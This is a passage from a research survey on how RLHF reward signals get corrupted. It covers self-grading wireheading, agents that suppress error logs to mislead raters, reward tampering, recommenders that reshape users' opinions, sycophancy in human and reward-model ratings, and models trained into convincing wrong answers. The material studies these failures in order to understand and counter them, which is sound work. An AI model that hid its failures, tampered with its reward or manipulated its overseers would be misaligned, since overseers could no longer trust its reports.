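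In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained models to write an answer and then a grade for it, using the grade as the reward. Every bad answer therefore had a corrupt version with a perfect grade. On a summarisation task, Llama 3.1 8B's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 when the reward came from an outside measure. Choosing at random among the top-graded texts wouldn't have helped, because nearly all of them were overrated. When the model still graded itself but the grades no longer affected the reward, it was less overconfident, but its grades still exceeded its accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when they set the reward.

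A large q also rules out majority voting among observers. If one falsehood had a million corrupt versions, and each version could corrupt the reports received there, the vote would need more than two million observers. A safe observer avoids that problem, but the learning theorem still assumes that the agent can visit every state. In practice, a reward model has to generalise from a few thousand rated answers to all the rest. One overrated answer can then raise the scores of similar unrated answers, which spreads the corruption beyond the original state.

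This objection is weaker against Taylor's version, which measures corruption by probability. It assumes that the starting model rarely writes answers that fool raters, which a developer can test by having experts check a sample of its answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a similar idea for best-of-N selection. It assumes that scores are accurate for typical answers and penalises answers that look atypical.

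The assumption is plausible for elaborate manipulation, which an ordinary starting model seldom produces, but much less plausible for sycophancy. If the starting model endorses 30% of false beliefs, a cap of ten times that rate exceeds 100% and has no effect. The assumption is also weaker when developers train in rounds, because each later round starts from a model trained on the previous round's ratings, and answers that fooled those raters are no longer rare.

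## The view that the language model shapes what raters see, believe and compare

A language model can write answers that a fixed corruption function overrates, but it can also affect its ratings through the people who give them. It can hide part of its work from raters, or change what they believe and want. It also writes the answers they compare, and if its better answers share an unwanted trait, training can make that trait more common even when every label is correct.

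### What the rater doesn't see

AI agents browse the web, run programs and edit files before they answer, and the person rating the result usually sees only part of this work. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, call this partial observation. In their model, a run is everything that happened while the agent worked, and the observation is the part that the rater sees. The rater forms a belief about which runs could have led to that observation and judges it by the average true reward under that belief:

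observed reward(run) = average true reward of the runs the rater thinks possible, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is

The raters' choices then follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with these averages as the scores. Apart from the missing information, such raters are close to ideal, since they have the right values and judge consistently. If a given run always produces the same observation, standard training with unlimited labels learns exactly this observed reward, up to a constant, and DPO has the same problem.

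A run's overestimation is the amount by which its observed reward exceeds its true reward, or zero if it doesn't. Underestimation is the reverse. Lang and colleagues average both over a policy's runs and define two failures relative to a reference policy, normally the one that is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation means that the policy has more overestimation and a higher observed reward than the reference.
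- Overjustification means that the policy has less underestimation and a lower true reward than the reference.

Overjustification is the less obvious failure because it leaves the rater better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail. The supervisor learns more, but the two of them have no time left to plan the next steps.

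They prove that if training picks a policy that isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't have the highest observed reward, at least one of these failures must occur. The reason is a simple identity between averages:

observed reward = true reward + overestimation − underestimation

The trained policy has a higher observed reward but a lower true reward than the truly best policy. So raters overestimate its reward more, which is called deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is called overjustification.

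### A log with a missing error

In their main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general programs on graphics cards. The rater sees only a log, and the agent can suppress error messages. The true rewards include a penalty r for hiding a failure:

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | What the log shows about CUDA | True reward |
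|---|---|---|
| Stops | Nothing | 1 |
| Installs CUDA successfully | A success message | 11 |
| Fails and logs the error | An error message | −4 |
| Fails and suppresses the error | Nothing | −4 − r |

Stopping and hiding a failure leave the same log. If the rater thinks that such a log means a hidden failure with probability h, both runs have an observed reward of 1 − h(5 + r). A logged failure has an observed reward of −4, so suppressing errors pays whenever

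h < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, suppressing errors raises the observed reward unless h, the rater's probability that silence means a hidden failure, is at least 83%. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time and h is 0.5. Logging errors earns an average of 3.5 in both true and observed reward. Suppressing them lowers the true reward to 3 but raises the observed reward to 4.5, so training favours suppression, a case of deceptive inflation.

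Making raters more suspicious can cause the opposite failure. If the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the drivers and collect its reward of 1. But when h is 0.9, the rater suspects a hidden failure and values stopping at −4.4. Attempting the installation with full logging has a true and an observed reward of −2.5, so training favors an attempt that will probably fail, because the full log shows the rater that the agent hid nothing.

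When the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, standard training never teaches the model to stop, however suspicious the rater is. An attempt with suppressed errors leaves a success message if it works and otherwise leaves the same log as stopping, so it always looks better than stopping.

Trust can't always solve the problem either. In another example from Lang and colleagues, the agent may install NumPy, a Python library, and a quiet installation logs nothing if it succeeds. Skipping the installation leaves the same empty log without risking a visible error, so a quiet installation never looks best to the rater. With even odds of success and a small penalty for long logs, the agent skips the installation if the rater believes there is more than a 30% chance that an empty log means success. Below that, it installs NumPy with a long log that the rater doesn't want. When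 Lang and colleagues trained reward models on a simulated rater's choices, the resulting policies switched between behaviours almost exactly where the formulas predicted.

The rater's belief is wrong here partly because it isn't updated as the policy changes. Once the agent always attempts CUDA with errors suppressed, a silent log always means failure, and a rater who knew this would set h to 1. Lang and colleagues show that observed and true reward agree on average if the rater knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly. They call this unrealistic, and training makes it harder to achieve because a belief that was accurate for the starting model can be wrong for the trained one.

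### Recovering the true reward from the rater's beliefs

A developer who knows what raters saw and believed can try to work backwards. For each observation, the labels reveal the average true reward of the runs that the rater thinks possible, up to a constant shared by all observations. Whether these averages determine the true rewards depends on two linear maps. B turns the rewards of runs into the averages that raters judge, and Γ (gamma) adds up the rewards of individual states to give the reward of a run. Lang and colleagues call what remains unknown the ambiguity:

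ambiguity = ker B ∩ im Γ

This set contains every change to the runs' rewards that B averages to zero and that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. If the only such change is zero, the labels determine every run's true reward up to a constant.

The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, and both have a true reward of 11. If the rater thinks the two equally likely, rewards of 111 with suppression and −89 without it would fit the labels just as well, because they also average 11. A developer with a perfect model of the rater's beliefs could therefore still train an agent that suppresses errors. The NumPy example passes because labels on runs that raters can tell apart determine the reward for skipping NumPy, and the average reward that raters assign to a silent log then gives the reward for a quiet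 installation.

Lang and colleagues tested four settings in which standard training had failed. Adding the correct belief model to training produced the truly best policy in three of them, although they attributed one of these successes to luck because some ambiguity remained. They also found a case where a reward function that fits every label leads to a worse policy than standard training does, so modelling beliefs isn't automatically safer.

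Belief models will never be exact, but without ambiguity, a small enough error in the model causes only a proportionally small error in the inferred rewards. A bigger obstacle is that the theory requires a belief about the computer's complete state, which no rater has. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) instead represents a belief as a list of features and their strengths. It proves that such a model can replace the true one for inferring rewards if it meets a condition called completeness. So far, the paper supports the approach with conceptual toy examples.

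### Raters who change their minds

The rater in this theory has fixed values, and what the rater observes depends only on what happened, so the agent can't mislead the rater just by reporting a success. A language model can mislead a rater that way, and it can also argue. If a confident answer convinces a rater that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, the rater will sincerely prefer that answer to the correction.

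*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cover people who change. The person has a cognitive state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects their judgments. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move the person from one θ to another.

This makes "true reward" ambiguous, because an action can be good according to one θ and bad according to another. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best for every cognitive state the person could reach. In their example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates seeing them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer, who rates them at +100, and he returns to his original state if the system stops. The original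 Bob wants the system never to show them, while the believer wants it to always show them.

The choice between the original and the later Bob depends on which kinds of influence are legitimate, and the mathematics doesn't specify that. Better measurement wouldn't help, because the model already assumes that both reward functions are known exactly. Most people would side with the original Bob. But the same numbers could describe music lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, and then many would side with the later self.

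Any bound on lost true reward therefore requires a decision about whose reward counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight options:

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | Changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Even more freedom to change people, because their earlier objections don't count |
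| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Holding people to views they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | The people they might have become without the AI | No credit for helping someone improve on that course, and some harmful influence remains |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but only policies that leave their natural development unchanged are allowed | Often permits little except doing nothing |
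| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Clickbait, and a less capable system |
| Privileged reward | One θ that the developer has chosen | Someone has to justify the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every θ that the person could reach | Often permits little except doing nothing |

Under real-time reward, showing Bob conspiracy theories for three steps earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which beats doing nothing. Under final reward, converting him is better even with a single step, because the converted Bob judges the whole sequence.

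Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to final reward, since raters compare answers after reading them. An answer can then score higher by flattering raters, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Carroll and colleagues also list RLHF as an example of myopic reward. As with MONA, a short horizon offers no protection if a single answer can sway the rater.

Initial reward ignores any change that the system causes, which makes it look safer. But if Bob starts as a believer, it rewards the system for keeping him one, even if he later begins to doubt. Maximising it can also push people away from their starting preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, though he would hate being one. A system that maximises his initial reward encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him at it, even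 though he then rates every further step at −10.

Changing the horizon doesn't reliably help. A short horizon rules out slow manipulation and leaves less time for influence to increase reward, but it also leaves out delayed harms, such as the loss of trust caused by clickbait. Carroll and colleagues consider deterministic problems with one possible, irreversible change in preferences. They prove that if the average reward per step can be higher after the change than without it, a system that maximises real-time reward will cause the change once its horizon is long enough.

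Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows only policies that every reachable self rates at least as highly as having the AI do nothing. Among these, it picks a policy to which no alternative is better for one self without being worse for another. In Bob's case, only inaction qualifies. They conclude that all eight objectives either risk harmful influence or are too cautious.

### Finding the incentive in a diagram

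A developer can check whether a training set-up could reward influence without deciding whose preferences count. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) do this with causal influence diagrams, which show the agent's decision, the reward it maximises and the variables in between, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if influencing that variable changes how much reward the agent gets. They prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the reward.

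In their example, a recommender chooses posts, the posts affect a user's opinions, and the opinions affect clicks. A recommender that maximises clicks can therefore gain by changing the user's opinions, and may make the user more emotional because that makes the user more predictable. They propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions no longer raises the reward. However, the predictions must describe the original user, and data from people already influenced by earlier posts would make them inaccurate.

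RLHF with a frozen reward model has a similar structure. No human rater reads the policy's answers while it trains, so the policy gains nothing by changing a rater's beliefs. But the reward model was trained on comparisons by people who had read the answers. If persuasive answers won those comparisons, the reward model can reward persuasion as if it were quality. The diagram shows that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is.

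Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same diagrams to agents that can influence the feedback used to update their reward function. Their toy agent should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly pays for rocks. A visit to the user corrects the mistake, and the agent can also edit the reward function itself. An ordinary reinforcement learner edits it to pay for both and collects both. They compare four alternatives:

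| What the agent maximises | What it does |
|---|---|
| Its current reward function, taking into account that a later change would alter its own behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Its current reward function, planning as if that function will never change | Neither avoids the user nor edits the function, and ends up collecting diamonds |
| The reward that the user intends, treating feedback as evidence about it | Visits the user, then collects diamonds |
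| The reward function that the user would have given if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Collects diamonds |

The evidence-based agent has no reason to corrupt its feedback, because false evidence would make it worse at finding the intended reward. But its designer has to specify how feedback, including feedback the agent has distorted, relates to what the user intends. The agent can't learn this relationship from data, because it never observes the intended reward. The fourth agent doesn't need this relationship specified, but it has to predict what the user would have said under the safe policy. It may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under that policy.

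All of this assumes that the intended reward is fixed. If the agent can change what the user wants, its actions can affect the reward through those wants. The evidence-based agent could then benefit from making the user easier to satisfy. The fourth agent is less exposed to this problem because its objective depends on what the user would have wanted without its influence. This makes it similar to the natural-shifts objective, which also gives no credit for changes of mind that the user has good reason to welcome.

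Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that falsify the input to their reward function, for instance by sticking pictures of diamonds over their own camera. They suggest basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world, since the pictures needn't change where it believes the diamonds are. When raters see only part of an agent's work, the equivalent would be to rate the agent on what it knows about that work as well as on the log it produces. Lang and colleagues suggest letting raters question the agent about what they can't see, but this requires a reliable way to find out what it knows.

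### An unwanted trait that comes with better answers

A preference label records which answer a rater preferred, but not why. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) showed in *Alignment Tampering* that this missing information is enough to let an unwanted trait spread, even when raters make no mistakes. They engineered a 7-billion-parameter model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI", a harmless stand-in for more worrying traits. GPT-4.1 ranked the model's answers by helpfulness and harmlessness.

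In 41.21% of the resulting pairs, only the winning answer had the trait, while in 0.12% only the losing answer had it. With human raters, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%. When the two answers had otherwise similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word in 79.4% of pairs. But a reward model trained on the preference data scored the answer with the word higher in 76.9% of such matched pairs, so it had learned to reward a trait that GPT-4.1 tended to reject.

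The trait became much more common under every standard way of using these labels:

| Method | Answers with the trait before | Answers with the trait after |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning or DPO | 19% | About 100% |
| Best-of-16 | 20% | 60% |
| Best-of-16, with a weaker link between trait and quality | 11% | 33% |
| Reinforcement learning on a different model without the link (Qwen3 4B) | 10% | 21% |
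| Reinforcement learning on a different model without the link (Llama 3.2 3B) | 11% | 15% |

When Hahm and colleagues removed the link between the trait and quality, best-of-N no longer increased the trait. With the link in place, best-of-N also increased nine other traits, including brand promotion, sexism and statements favouring the model's survival. The effect doesn't require the model to detect that it is in training.

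The last two rows of the table show that the labels can pass the trait on to a model that never had the link. The trait can also increase without biased labels. Hahm and colleagues ran best-of-N with four outside reward models, all of which preferred the answer without the word in matched pairs. The trait still increased because the answers containing it were better in other ways. This result fits the covariance theorem of Shapira and colleagues. Correcting the reward model therefore isn't enough if the policy rarely writes good answers without the trait.

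The corrupted share, as the worst-case theory defines it, could be zero here. But the data lack coverage because the pairs rarely vary the trait while holding quality constant, so the labels provide little evidence about the trait's own value. More labels on the same kinds of answers wouldn't fix this.

A small amount of such data can be enough for best-of-N to increase the trait. Hahm and colleagues built preference datasets in which 0%, 3% or 5% of the pairs had the trait only in the winning answer, and took the rest from HH-RLHF. At 5%, best-of-N increased the trait about as much as it had with the original dataset. One likely reason is that few HH-RLHF pairs have the word in only one of the two answers, so little in the other 95% contradicts the pattern.

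Robust reward models helped only partly. Hahm and colleagues tried InfoRM and RRM, which aim to filter out irrelevant features, and WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models. Under reinforcement learning, InfoRM kept the trait to at most 59% of answers and RRM to at most 67%, but their policies beat the starting model in only 64% and 70% of comparisons, respectively. WARM's policy won more than 90% of comparisons, but nearly all its answers had the trait. Under best-of-N, the trait increased almost equally with all three.

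Repeated rounds of labelling eventually slowed the trait's spread. Once nearly every answer contained the trait, both answers in most new pairs had it, so comparing them no longer reinforced it. By the fifth round, training increased the trait much less, but it also improved the answers more slowly. Hahm and colleagues also tried to detect the problem by looking for prompts where the answers split into two distinct groups, one scoring higher, but this method had a false positive rate of 56%.

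The researchers engineered the link between trait and quality, so their results don't show how often ordinary training produces one. But they cite earlier work in which reward models trained to favour truthful statements also showed a political bias, which suggests that these links can arise unplanned. A developer could look for such links by counting how often a trait appears only in the winning answer and how often only in the losing one. A large imbalance could also mean that raters like the trait itself, so the developer would then need to ask raters to compare answers that differ in little else.

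## Do rating errors depend on what the answer says? The evidence on sycophancy

Under the random-noise model with a single flip rate, raters make errors equally often, regardless of what the answers say. The other corruption models allow errors to be more common for some content. Sycophancy is the best-studied possible case, because researchers can pair an answer that endorses a user's false belief with one that corrects it.

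Raters who choose the endorsement too often may share the false belief or like supportive answers, the two explanations behind Shapira and colleagues' conjecture. Only errors that come from sharing the belief should disappear on questions where raters know the facts. A third possibility is that raters treat agreement as a sign of correctness, which is sensible if users are usually right and the rater can't check. If users are right about 80% of their claims, a rater who always sides with them errs on only 20% of claims, but those are all the claims where the user holds a false belief.

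### The 2023 study

Much of the later work builds on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. They fitted a logistic regression to predict the rater's choice from these features. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum of features as the score, so each weight estimates how much raters value a feature when the others are equal. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

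No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone had a larger effect in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favoured truthful answers. A 56% chance of winning, 6 points above even, corresponds to a score lead of 0.24, compared with 0.405 for the 60/40 split in the running example.

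This result fits all three explanations. GPT-4 judged whether an answer matched the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", whether or not the beliefs were true. Some of this matching is good service, such as giving a short recipe to a user who prefers short recipes. Truthfulness was a separate feature in the regression, which should remove the part of the effect that comes from users being right, but only as far as GPT-4 could tell what was true.

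Sharma and colleagues also tested 266 specific misconceptions. To get persuasive sycophantic answers, they told a language model to deceive, sampled 4,096 answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these answers above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", for 95% of the misconceptions. That is weak evidence of a preference for agreement, because the bare correction explains nothing. The sycophantic answers usually scored below a full paragraph of refutation, but they scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions, those that Claude 2 was most likely to call true.

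Five crowd workers then compared each sycophantic answer with the full refutation, giving 1,330 judgments. They weren't allowed to look anything up, and they usually chose the refutation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Since the workers hadn't written the prompts, the sycophantic answers weren't flattering them, and the link with difficulty suggests that many of them didn't know the facts. But a rater who guesses will choose the false answer half the time, whatever the user believes, so the experiment shows that error rates vary between items, not that raters favour agreement. To show that, the researchers would have had to hold the claim fixed and vary the user's belief about it. Some of the hardest "misconceptions" are also debatable, such as the claim that processed food has made human diets worse.

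### Human ratings sorted by whether the user was right

Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI grader find users' claims in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment and judge whether each was valid. The grader also placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. In HH-RLHF, raters chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment.

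Part of this preference is for answers that agree with users who are right. On valid factual claims, the gaps were 14.5, 14.2 and 4.1 points. Raters' net preference for inappropriate agreement, meaning agreement with claims that called for correction, ranged from 0.1 to 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their data weaken the simple story that raters generally reward flattery.

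Those net figures make the problem look smaller than it is, because in 80–87% of pairs the two answers didn't differ in this respect. It is more informative to look only at pairs where exactly one answer agreed inappropriately, and to compare them with pairs where exactly one answer made the opposite mistake of strongly challenging a valid claim. The published percentages are enough to work out how often raters chose the mistaken answer:

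| Dataset | Raters chose the answer that wrongly agreed | Raters chose the answer that wrongly pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 39% |

Raters who cared about accuracy and could recognise it would choose the mistaken answer well under half the time in both columns. The actual raters did so for wrong pushback but not for wrong agreement. If the two mistakes were equally serious and otherwise similar, random flips at a single rate would not produce this difference.

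That condition may not hold. An answer that wrongly agrees could be more detailed or better written than the other answer, and raters may recognise a valid claim more easily than an invalid one. The grader also makes mistakes, which probably pull the percentages towards 50 by adding pairs in which the answers don't really differ. Even so, these results are the most direct evidence available, because they come from human labels rather than from a model trained on them. Pairs with one wrongly agreeing answer made up 13–20% of the comparisons in which the user made a claim. In the running example, raters choose the flattering answer in 60% of such pairs, and those pairs make up 10% of the data. The example therefore exaggerates the bias somewhat, but not the share of pairs it affects.

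All three explanations predict the pattern in the table. A rater who always sided with the user, whether out of shared belief, kindness or trust in users, would choose every answer that wrongly agreed and none that wrongly pushed back.

The user's attitude helps separate a shared false belief from a liking for supportive answers. Among valid claims, the preference for the more agreeable answer was stronger when the user seemed closed to disagreement than when the user invited criticism. The gaps were 21.8 and 13.4 points, respectively, in Chatbot Arena, 19.3 and 13.9 in HH-RLHF, and 8.6 and 3.2 in Community Alignment. A shared false belief can't explain this difference, since the claims were valid in both groups. It fits a liking for supportive answers, although users who seemed closed to disagreement may also have been surer of their facts. For claims that no one could verify, such as what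 the user's boss had done, only Chatbot Arena showed a stronger preference for agreement when the user seemed closed to disagreement.

The bias also depends on the dataset. As the harm from wrong agreement went from low to high, the overall preference for agreeable answers rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. For false claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the preference was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, far lower than in Chatbot Arena.

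### Tests on reward models

A reward model learns from labels, so if it scores agreement too highly, the raters may have done the same. This evidence is indirect, because the fault could also come from the model's pretraining text, from labels made by AI systems, or from a link between agreement and some other quality that raters liked.

Shapira and colleagues found that public reward models favoured agreement on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The prompts were factual questions where the user either tentatively suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's first answer. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then compared the two groups' average scores so that one unusually well-written answer couldn't decide the result. Agreement scored higher slightly more often when the user challenged the assistant. But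 the reward model might have scored the wrong answer higher on some of these prompts even if the user had suggested nothing, so the figure doesn't separate a bias towards agreement from other factual errors.

Their best-of-N test used answers from a different language model, and the change was in the predicted direction. This result was partly expected, since a reward model's scores were used both to sort the prompts and to select the answers. The test does show that a score gap measured on one model's answers predicts the effect of selecting among another's, but it provides no further evidence about the raters.

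In *One Bias After Another*, Fein and colleagues dealt with the problem of ignorance. They kept only questions on which a reward model gave its highest score to the correct option when the user had suggested nothing. They then added a suggestion from the user and recorded how often the reward model favoured the suggested answer:

| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a correct suggestion |
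|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (an older model) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI, based on Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, based on Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, based on Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, based on Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |

A reward model can also pass the filter by a narrow margin, and then any change to the prompt might make it score another answer higher. The last column helps to check for this, because a correct suggestion should not move a model away from the correct answer. The AllenAI model almost never switched in that case, which means that its 58% reflects the user's wrong suggestion and not a general sensitivity to prompt changes. DeBERTa switched 40% of the time even when the user had suggested the correct answer, so its 63% is much harder to interpret.

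Even with the filter, agreement with the user may be some evidence that an answer is correct. Suppose there are two candidate answers and users pick the right one 80% of the time. A judge who is 70% confident in one answer should switch if the user names the other, while a judge who is 90% confident should not. Fein and colleagues' filter establishes which answer scored highest, but not how confident the reward model was. When they removed the agreement direction from the reward models' activations, they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing some other problem. We would expect this if the reward models had learned from data in which agreeing answers were often good.

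An older result suggests that ignorance doesn't explain all rating errors. When Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers before the conversation that Claude 2's reward model was scoring, the reward model selected less sycophantic answers, so it must already have had some of the information needed to tell the answers apart. Without that request, it selected a sycophantic answer for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions when the candidates came from a model told to be sycophantic. Always selecting a truthful answer when there was one would have reduced this to about 25%.

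The behaviour of a trained language model is even weaker evidence about raters. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. In a separate test with an earlier Claude model, best-of-N selection with Claude 2's reward model reduced two forms of sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that sycophancy can spread through preference data on neutral topics, depending on which language model helped to generate the data. A model trained on such data could become sycophantic even if no rater favoured agreement.

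### AI systems as raters

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler and colleagues looked for the bias in labels that AI systems made by following Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. The researchers turned the constitution into a list of 329 behaviours and used the 89 relevant to their tests. Three open-weight models ranked sets of candidate answers by the constitution and separately scored each answer on each behaviour. For each model, the researchers fitted the weights that best predicted its rankings from its scores.

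The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma 3 12B, close to zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. The Gemma rater therefore rewarded sycophancy despite being instructed to discourage it. The experiment is a reason for caution about replacing human raters with AI systems, but it provides little evidence of how common the problem is.

The Gemma data separate the explanations better than most of the human data. To score sycophancy, the grader compared an answer with new answers to the same prompt without the user's opinion and checked whether the substance had changed, so an answer that would have been equally positive anyway didn't count. In the sycophancy task, users said that they liked or disliked a poem or a mathematical solution and asked for feedback. Whether a user likes a solution is a poor guide to whether it is correct, and Gemma had nothing to gain from flattery. The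 remaining explanation is something like a preference for supportive answers, perhaps learned in earlier training. However, Gemma supplied both the rankings and the scores, so a mistake in how it recognised sycophancy could have affected the weight, as could an overlap between sycophancy and the other 88 behaviours.

### What the evidence rules out

A single flip rate for all comparisons doesn't fit the evidence. Crowd workers erred more on harder misconceptions, and raters in all three public datasets were worse at rejecting answers that wrongly agreed with the user than answers that wrongly pushed back. Content-dependent errors can also affect what a policy learns. When Gaebler and colleagues flipped labels towards gender stereotypes in job recommendations, ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the trained policy, which then recommended films along stereotypical lines too.

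Massart noise allows the error rate to vary in this way, but only below one half. The average rates of 58% in HH-RLHF and 55% in Chatbot Arena exceed that limit if the answers that wrongly agreed with the user were really worse overall. That is likely when an answer endorses a dangerous medical claim, but less likely when it makes a trivial mistake and is otherwise excellent. Dawid and Skene's error tables don't help either if raters share a misconception.

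The worst-case corruption model is still consistent with the evidence because it allows any pattern of errors, and the human data give a rough estimate of the corrupted share. If unbiased raters would choose wrong agreement only as often as the actual raters chose wrong pushback, the excess wrong agreement amounts to about 1.5% of the comparisons with a claim in Community Alignment, 2.6% in HH-RLHF and 5.8% in Chatbot Arena. These figures probably overestimate the agreement bias, because the same bias would also make raters reject pushback more often than unbiased raters would, so the assumed rate for unbiased raters is too low. The figures also leave out every other kind of error.

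Raters favor agreement in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, as the agreement-bias model predicts, but the evidence shows that this preference isn't universal. Shapira and colleagues define their bias statistic separately for each prompt, so their theory can handle the variation. But a developer can't assume that a bias measured on one group of raters or one topic holds for another.

Everitt and colleagues' fixed corruption function also fits the evidence. These studies leave open the stronger possibility that a language model makes its raters less accurate as it trains, because none of them collected new human ratings during training.

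## Do rating errors grow as the language model is trained? The evidence on persuasion

To learn whether rating errors grow during training, researchers need people to judge a language model's answers from before and after training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* and found that raters approved far more of the wrong answers after training. Such an increase can happen in two ways.

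On the fixed-error reading, training leads the language model to write more of the answers that raters would have misjudged all along. Everitt and colleagues' fixed corruption function models errors this way. On the changed-rater reading, contact with the language model alters the raters' beliefs or standards, so they approve answers they would once have rejected.

Raters can come to approve a much larger share of wrong answers even if their error rate for each kind of answer stays the same. Suppose they approve 30% of clumsy wrong answers and 70% of polished ones. If the polished share of wrong answers rises from 10% to 90%, the share of wrong answers they approve rises from 34% to 66%.

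An answer that convinces a rater as they read it fits the fixed-error reading, because it would also have convinced the same rater before the model was trained. The changed-rater reading requires a lasting effect, where reading the answer changes how the rater judges later ones.

### Raters before and after training

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, from the QuALITY dataset, the language model picked one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, from the APPS dataset, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for the problem (34 on average).

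Automated rewards replaced human raters during training. For reading, one version of the experiment used a reward model fitted to people's verdicts on earlier arguments, and another used a general reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, a program earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests. This resembled how people in a pilot study had checked programs, using two or three simple tests of their own. This reward agreed with human verdicts (correlation 0.59) almost as well as the humans agreed with each other (0.63).

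For the final judgments, 35 experienced readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Each group judged answers to 250 questions and earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know which model had written an answer, and nobody saw the same question twice.

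| Task and training reward | Rater accuracy before training | Rater accuracy after | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 57.1% | 41.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 59.2% | 51.8% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 68.7% | 54.3% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The paper's abstract gives the rise in false positives as 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, but these figures are percentage points. In relative terms, raters approved about 60% more of the wrong answers in each case. The overall approval rate rose by 6 to 14 points, while the share of correct answers barely changed.

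In the first row, raters did worse than chance. An unsure verdict counted as a rejection, so some of those errors are correct answers that raters were unsure about. The last two columns don't have this problem, because an unsure verdict there counts in the rater's favour. They also cover only questions that both models got wrong, which rules out the possibility that the trained model failed on harder questions.

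Laziness doesn't explain the result either. Readers used their full three minutes on both models' answers, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the experiment, made more errors on the trained model's answers. After training, the model's arguments for wrong choices were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read but better at passing simple tests.

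These data fit the fixed-error reading better. The same people judged both models' answers without knowing which was which, so a lasting decline in their judgment should have raised errors on both sets, but errors were much higher on one set than on the other. The comparison can't rule out an additional decline that affected both sets equally.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness and had people judge the answers to a subset of 160 questions. The models gave more right answers, and false approvals rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. So training doesn't inevitably make a model's mistakes harder to catch, and much depends on whether it rewards answers for being correct or only for seeming so.

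### How realistic was the training?

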